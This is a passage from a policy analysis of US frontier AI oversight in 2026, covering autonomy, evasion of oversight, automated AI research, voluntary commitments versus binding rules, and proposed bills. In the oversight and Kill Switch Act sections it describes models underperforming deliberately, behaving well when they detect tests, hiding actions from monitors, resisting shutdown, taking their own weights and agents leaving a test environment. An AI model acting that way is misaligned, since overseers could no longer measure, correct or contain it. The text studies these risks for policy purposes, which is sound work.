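The overlap between self-replication and hacking is weakest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. To get a copy of itself, such a model could skip the break-in, the stage that most resembles hacking, so it might replicate with only moderate cyber skills. The unpublished federal framework reportedly exempts open models. AISI estimated from outside data that they were four to eight months behind closed models in 2025, so officials would have only a short time before exempt models matched the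 abilities of current closed ones.

### Autonomy as a multiplier

The usual measure of autonomy is the length of task a model can finish alone, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In late 2023, the best models AISI tested almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40% of such tasks. The length of cyber task that models could finish in half of attempts was doubling about every eight months, and AISI thought the real doubling time might be shorter.

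At that rate, a model that could handle one-hour tasks in mid-2025 would have a successor able to handle tasks of almost five hours by the end of 2026:

1 hour × 2^(18 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.8 hours

Models such as Mythos Preview, which developed complete exploits overnight, suggest that this estimate is too low.

There is a good case against treating autonomy as a danger in its own right. A rule that covered every model able to work alone for a day would soon cover most of the industry. Tests of other capabilities also capture some autonomy, as when the NSA measures whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack without help.

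Officials could instead treat autonomy as something that makes another danger worse, since a criminal whose model needs constant direction can run only a few attacks at once. OpenAI's own policy takes this approach. It requires a separate report on how the company would stop a model from causing harm by itself if the model can carry out a dangerous plan over a long period without human direction and also reaches a high level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. A federal framework could ask for the same report without restricting autonomous models that are otherwise harmless.

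### Who would measure evasion of oversight

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee. No American agency is responsible for checking whether this is true of the models American companies sell.

The omission is partly due to how federal instruments are written. They mostly concern what a model can do, whereas evasion also depends on what it tends to do. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a liar. Officials would want to know whether it deceives people unprompted, but tests might miss this if the model detects them and behaves well as a result.

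That difficulty is also the best reason to include evasion, because it affects every other test. A model that deliberately does badly could fall below the NSA's cyber threshold even if it is very good at hacking. AISI found in 2025 that models could underperform deliberately when told to, although it had not found one doing so without being told. OpenAI's approach is either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. Officials could adopt the same rule for the cyber threshold without waiting for a perfect way to detect deliberate underperformance.

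The choice of agency depends on the kind of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents.

CAISI is the obvious agency to run audits. It already receives models with reduced safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told it to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems. He could extend that instruction to American models without a new executive order. The NSA will see some models first, but its results are classified, so independent researchers could not check or improve its methods.

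Outside organisations could help the government test models. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection of responses to the June order, Theo Bearman pointed out that the classified testing process has no apparent role for independent evaluators. He proposed standards for giving qualified outsiders access to models, because government testers might not be able to keep up alone.

Only the developer can realistically monitor a model in use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing and passes suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators. The company estimated that the system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A federal agency could not do this for every developer, but it could ask companies what their monitoring had found and how much activity they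 had left unmonitored. OpenAI's earlier monitoring, for example, did not cover every training run that used tools.

Investigators would need records from the company and enough independence to publish unwelcome conclusions. That is an awkward role for CAISI, because it is also the industry's main contact in government and officials have reportedly paused its public reports.

Whoever does the testing will need secure facilities. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its testing only that week, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. An American agency told to test for evasion next month might not be ready to do it safely.

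### Automated AI research

Companies already treat automated AI research as a serious risk. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category in the same revision that removed persuasion, because a sudden acceleration could be hard to notice and impossible to reverse. It set two levels:

- A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
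- It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a research scientist of superhuman ability, or if it makes a generation of progress take one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months.

OpenAI gives producing a new generation of models in four weeks as its example of the "Critical" level. It promised to halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

The government's review under the June order can last 30 days, slightly longer than four weeks. If a company produced a new generation every four weeks and submitted each model for the full period, officials could still be testing one model after the company had finished the next and its own staff had stopped using the one under review.

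Despite this, no published presidential instrument since Biden's 2024 memorandum has named the capability as something to test. Officials have understandable reasons to leave it out. Faster research is one of the main benefits they expect from AI, and they want American companies to have it before Chinese ones do. The work itself harms nobody, and it is hard to separate from ordinary programming, since a model that fixes errors in a company's training software is doing some AI research.

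These reasons would justify objecting to a ban or a licence, but not to a requirement to keep the government informed. An administration that wants to win a race with China should want to know how fast American AI is advancing. The Action Plan made a similar argument for testing models.

### Why tests before release miss internal models

A company can benefit from automated research without releasing anything. Suppose it finishes a model in January and gives thousands of copies to its researchers. The model helps design a successor, which the company finishes in May and sells in July. Under the June order, the government could see the successor for 30 days before the company gave it to partners. The model that did the research would never enter this process because it had no release date.

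Testing the second model would not make up for this. If the first model had hidden mistakes in its work, the evidence would be in the company's research records, and the second model might show no sign of them. A test of one model cannot show how fast a company is progressing either, because that also depends on how many copies the company runs, how much computing power it gives them and how much of their work its staff check. Officials would have to get these facts from the company.

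In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also restricted research that could reach the internet. OpenAI made these decisions before Astra's release, and no published federal instrument required it to make them or to tell officials about the danger.

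AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. AISI hopes to work with companies to develop good practices that could later become formal standards, rather than impose requirements on them.

Some companies have already chosen earlier points for their reviews. Flynn and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind would review customer products and also large internal deployments of models that reached its warning levels for AI research. OpenAI's reviews cover important AI agents used only by its staff if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI may also test a model partway through development if it expects a severe risk.

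The government could use similar points. Biden's reporting duty applied to planned training, so a company would have had to report a large model even if it never meant to sell it. A new rule might apply when a company first gives a model to a large part of its staff, or lets many copies of it do research without close supervision. Either event would come well before release, and a company could recognise it fairly easily.

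Companies would object that this exposes their most valuable secrets early, and that they produce too many versions of a model during training for officials to usefully examine. Both objections are reasonable, but a company could report the few versions it relied on most and describe its safeguards without handing over the weights. If it kept its best model for its own researchers, the government would at least know that the model existed.

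## The case for voluntary commitments and the case for binding rules

A company that keeps its most powerful model for its own researchers will tell the government about it only if it chooses to or is required to. Since 2023, presidents have mostly let companies choose. There are serious arguments for both voluntary commitments and binding rules, and researchers have now collected enough evidence to test several of these arguments.

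### The case for voluntary measures

A president can ask companies for voluntary commitments at any time but has no clear statutory power to license AI models. Passing a new statute can take years, and stretching an old one leads to disputes like the one over Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Voluntary commitments can also outlast a presidency. Trump ended the reporting requirement Biden had imposed on his first day back in office, but the companies' 2023 commitments stayed in place.

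Tests of AI models are immature and change quickly. If a 2023 regulation had prescribed a particular hacking test, companies might still have to run it long after every leading model could pass it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, use the same methods in several countries and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble.

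Companies may also share more with officials who cannot punish them. An engineer who finds that an unreleased model can hack into banks will probably speak freely to a government tester who can only give advice. If the tester could block the release, the company's lawyers would want to approve the engineer's emails first.

Binding rules can also do harm. Trump's officials argued in 2025 that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China and favour large firms over small ones. Requiring a licence to release a model could also amount to a "prior restraint", where the government stops expression before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, relayed this objection to the June 2026 export controls and predicted that companies would hold back new models if officials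 kept restricting them without explanation. The newsletter opposes licensing but calls on Congress to pass a safety law with clear standards and transparent procedures.

### The case for binding rules

Under a voluntary system, a company can refuse to take part, sign up and do very little, or withdraw when its commitments become expensive to keep, for example because a valuable model has an alarming test result.

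Careful companies can also lose business to careless ones. Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs another month of safety work, and each must choose whether to finish that work or release the model now. The table shows one company's profit in invented units.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 5 |
| Company releases now | 12 | 8 |

Each company earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited. A law that made both wait would leave both better off. A promise to wait helps only if each company trusts the other to keep it.

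Real companies do not always behave this way. Anthropic, for example, held back Claude Mythos Preview. But if safety depends on companies making such decisions, the least careful company determines how safe the whole system is.

Outsiders also cannot check most promises. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a government test is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret test cannot do. Londoño also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if officials had approved the model.

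Finally, a published law can hold companies to the same standard and give them a way to appeal. In June 2026, officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI without a published standard. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use this informal power to secretly demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. A voluntary system backed by threats could therefore restrict speech too, and a company would find it harder to challenge a private request in court than a written order.

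### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders for red-team testing, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

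On average, companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The results also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelling audio and visual content | 92% on average |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% on average |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
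| Protecting model weights | 17% on average |
| Red-team testing for every listed risk | 2 of 16 companies |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |

The labelling score is inflated because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. For model weights, the paper gives 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.

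The results for red-team testing matter most for dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all the risks on the White House list, which included self-replication. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their separate 2024 testing agreements. The other 14 may have done more than they disclosed, since the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and there are good reasons not to publish details of how they guard model weights.

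The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but each had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

This is mixed evidence for voluntary measures. The leading developers could show evidence of most of what they had promised, which is more than critics of unenforceable commitments might have expected. But a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies had tested for the listed dangers. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, with a public progress report after, for example, six months. The White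 House could have asked for all of this in 2023 without a new statute.

### What companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Many developers now publish safety frameworks, a practice that spread quickly without any federal law requiring it. The frameworks explain how developers will test their most capable models and what they will do if the results are bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

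*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Any of the companies could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

Most frameworks left the important decisions open. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Most companies made almost no commitment to look for dangers they had not already thought of. Several judged their risk relative to that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

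The comparison with aviation is harsh because AI companies have had only a few years to develop these methods, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The study also scored written commitments, so a company that is more careful in practice would get no credit for it. But the scores do measure how far outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, and a company could hardly violate a framework under which it "may consider" pausing.

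Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers for a Future of Life Institute assessment covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first overall, with a C+. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, so its grades warrant some caution. But Stelling and colleagues had also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

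The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also contains some evidence that binding law improves voluntary documents. Five companies, including OpenAI and Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The timing counts against the idea that legal duties make companies less open. It does not prove that the laws caused the improvement, because the companies' models were also becoming more dangerous.

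### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary programmes for much longer. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association started in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, above all the Union Carbide disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, so even careful companies had a reason to want careless ones to improve.

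The association required its roughly 180 members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the programme.

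Some scholars had expected programmes like this to work without penalties because companies would shame laggards, adopt new values and learn better methods from one another. Others had expected polluters to join to look respectable, and members to adopt the codes on paper while leaving the real work to someone else. King and Lenox compared members with non-members and found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

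In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The representative thereby partly conceded the critics' point. Lenox said in the same article that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

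The 2023 White House commitments are the closest parallel in AI. They too set out activities rather than results, with no outside check or penalty. AI companies also share a reputation, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring regulation for all of them.

But AI has only a handful of leading developers, and cooperation is generally easier in small groups. A very large company may also gain so much from a safe industry that it will pay for safety even if others do not, as King and Lenox suggest DuPont might have done. Both differences make voluntary measures more promising for AI than for chemicals. However, a chemical company that reduces its pollution slowly does limited damage each year, while one failure with a model that can help make a biological weapon could cause irreversible harm.

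Researchers could study Responsible Care because federal law already required many American plants to report their toxic emissions. AI has no equivalent public data, so it would be hard to tell whether a voluntary AI programme was working without first requiring some disclosure by law.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry, whose safety body is backed by a government regulator. That body twice gave its assessment of a member to the regulator, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Self-regulation may therefore work best when companies know the government can intervene. The export controls of June 2026 gave AI companies a similar reason to cooperate, but nuclear operators know who their regulator is and can read its rules.

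### Immature tests, openness and delay

The argument about immature tests holds for some rules but not others. Stelling and colleagues found that the best practices of all 12 companies combined would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, but 75% on governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions. AI companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, but they are still inventing ways to measure a model's dangers. A law could therefore require every large developer to be audited and to name a person in charge of risk, and leave the choice of tests to experts who can revise it each year.

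Whether companies share more when officials cannot punish them is harder to settle. CAISI's many evaluations under voluntary agreements are good evidence that companies will cooperate without a legal duty. But most of the companies in Wang and colleagues' study had no testing agreement with the government, so the absence of a threat was not enough to persuade them to sign one. One solution is to keep the people who help a company test its model from also deciding whether to restrict it, though companies would still worry that the testers might pass on what they learned.

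A rule's effect on competition with China depends mainly on how long it delays the release of new models. A duty to report test results takes a large company some staff hours but doesn't delay a release. A 30-day hold on every new model could matter when companies release models every few months, but the delay would be the same whether the hold was voluntary or required. Concern about speed is therefore a reason to keep reviews short, but only a weak reason to make them optional.

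Congress can mostly protect small firms by exempting them, since few of them can afford to train the most powerful models. A secret voluntary system can favour large companies too.

### Compulsory disclosure with voluntary testing

The government could require companies to disclose what they have done without telling them which tests to run, so officials would not need to know the right test in advance. A company would have to publish its safety framework, summarise its test results and report serious incidents. Outsiders could then check companies' promises, and the requirement would apply equally to every company of a certain size. Compelled disclosure can also raise First Amendment problems, but courts usually accept a duty to state facts more readily than a ban on publishing.

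A reporting requirement could lead companies to test less so that they have less to report. Lawmakers could discourage this by making each company publicly list the dangerous capabilities it had not tested for. A developer might be willing to skip a test for self-replication, but it would probably be less willing to tell its customers and competitors that it had skipped the test.

Penalties for breaking a framework create a similar problem, because they give companies a legal reason to promise very little. California's fine has this weakness, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Minimum requirements for a framework's contents would help.

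### Independent evaluators

A government that does not trust companies to evaluate themselves and has too few testers of its own can use outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to do this within Executive Order 14409. It points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

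Under the October 2026 proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres to assess models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

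This would add time and cost to each review. The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which uses the same companies' models and has been in a dispute with one of them. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Published criteria for trusted partners would do more to counter that pressure, because an excluded company could show that it had met them.

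Letting companies hire evaluators is cheaper for the government but gives the evaluators a reason to please their customers. A licence that officials can revoke reduces this problem. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that licensed evaluators could compete and improve their methods, so the law would not need to prescribe a single test. Competition will improve safety only if officials check the evaluators' work, because a company may otherwise choose the most lenient evaluator.

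### Purchasing conditions

The federal government can also refuse to buy AI models that nobody has independently tested. It already has a similar system for cloud computing, FedRAMP, in which assessors check a service's security before agencies use it. The Federation of American Scientists modeled its own proposal on FedRAMP. Agencies could likewise require test results for biological and cyber capabilities before buying an AI model.

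A president can do much of this without Congress. But a purchasing condition has little influence over a developer with few government customers, and none over a model that a company never offers for sale. It is therefore useful alongside disclosure but a poor substitute for it.

### A temporary power to restrict a model

None of these options lets officials stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. Officials would have to disclose how they use it, and their decisions could be challenged in court and perhaps overruled by Congress.

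A time limit on a suspension would require officials to produce new evidence to extend it, and a short suspension can be enough to fix a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new safeguard against the reported jailbreak in less than three weeks. A suspension would help less if a model's weights were already public.

It is harder to decide how much evidence officials should need. Suppose that a 45-day suspension would cost a developer and its customers $2 billion, and that it would certainly prevent the feared attack. If the attack would do $1 billion of damage and injure nobody, the suspension would cost more than the attack. If the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the suspension would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%:

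$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002

Officials should have to estimate how bad a harm could be and how likely it is, not just show that it would exceed some minimum. A court could then check whether the estimate was reasonable. But if judges required proof that harm was probable, officials could not act against the worst dangers when they should.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several combinations of these measures in 2026. The mildest was the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and reports and hire licensed auditors certified by CAISI. The draft therefore combines compulsory disclosure with independent evaluation. The Future of Privacy Forum's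 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that it would protect whistleblowers and block some state AI laws for three years.

Obernolte and Trahan developed part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four other members. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time of release. Larger developers would also need an annual audit and a framework that met minimum standards. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed evaluator with continuing access to their records. Start-ups would mostly avoid the heavier duties, which addresses much of the objection that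 binding rules entrench large firms.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only inside the company. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The act is the most complete of the middle options because it combines disclosure, outside evaluation and a limited emergency power.

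The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, concentrates on emergencies. It would make large AI companies maintain the ability to shut down their models, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for these orders, so on this point it is stricter than the FRONTIER Act.

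Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require outside evaluation but make it much harder to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if the risk were imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

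The three proposals with a power to stop a model differ in when officials could use it and what part judges would play:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides first | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
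| What the courts do | Review the order afterwards | Review the order afterwards | Decide whether to issue the order |

The FRONTIER Act would let the developer demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The Kill Switch Act would let the developer ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days.

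Waiting for an incident is a serious weakness in the Kill Switch Act. Its list of incidents is mostly good. It covers models that hide their actions from monitors, resist shutdown or obtain their own weights without permission, but it excludes anything that happens during red-team or other structured tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a test. Officials could have replied that the agents had left the controlled environment, but the law should settle in advance whether the exclusion still applies in that case.

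Critics of Anthropic's draft objected most to its evaluators and its court procedure. Evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". A judge deciding whether to block a model would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

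After what happened in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved before officials could shut down its products. Federal judges can hear emergency requests within days, so going to court first need not prevent a timely response. The one-sided instruction to the judge is harder to defend. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies". Anthropic later promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

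Other bills lean further towards either voluntary measures or binding rules. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before release but keep incident reporting voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying the most powerful models without government testing, a requirement close to the licensing that Trump's order disclaimed.

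The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passed, it would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose, as they arguably did in June. But this limit would depend on the reason officials give. A Commerce Secretary who cited access by foreign military intelligence, and did not mention catastrophe, might still be able to send the same letter.
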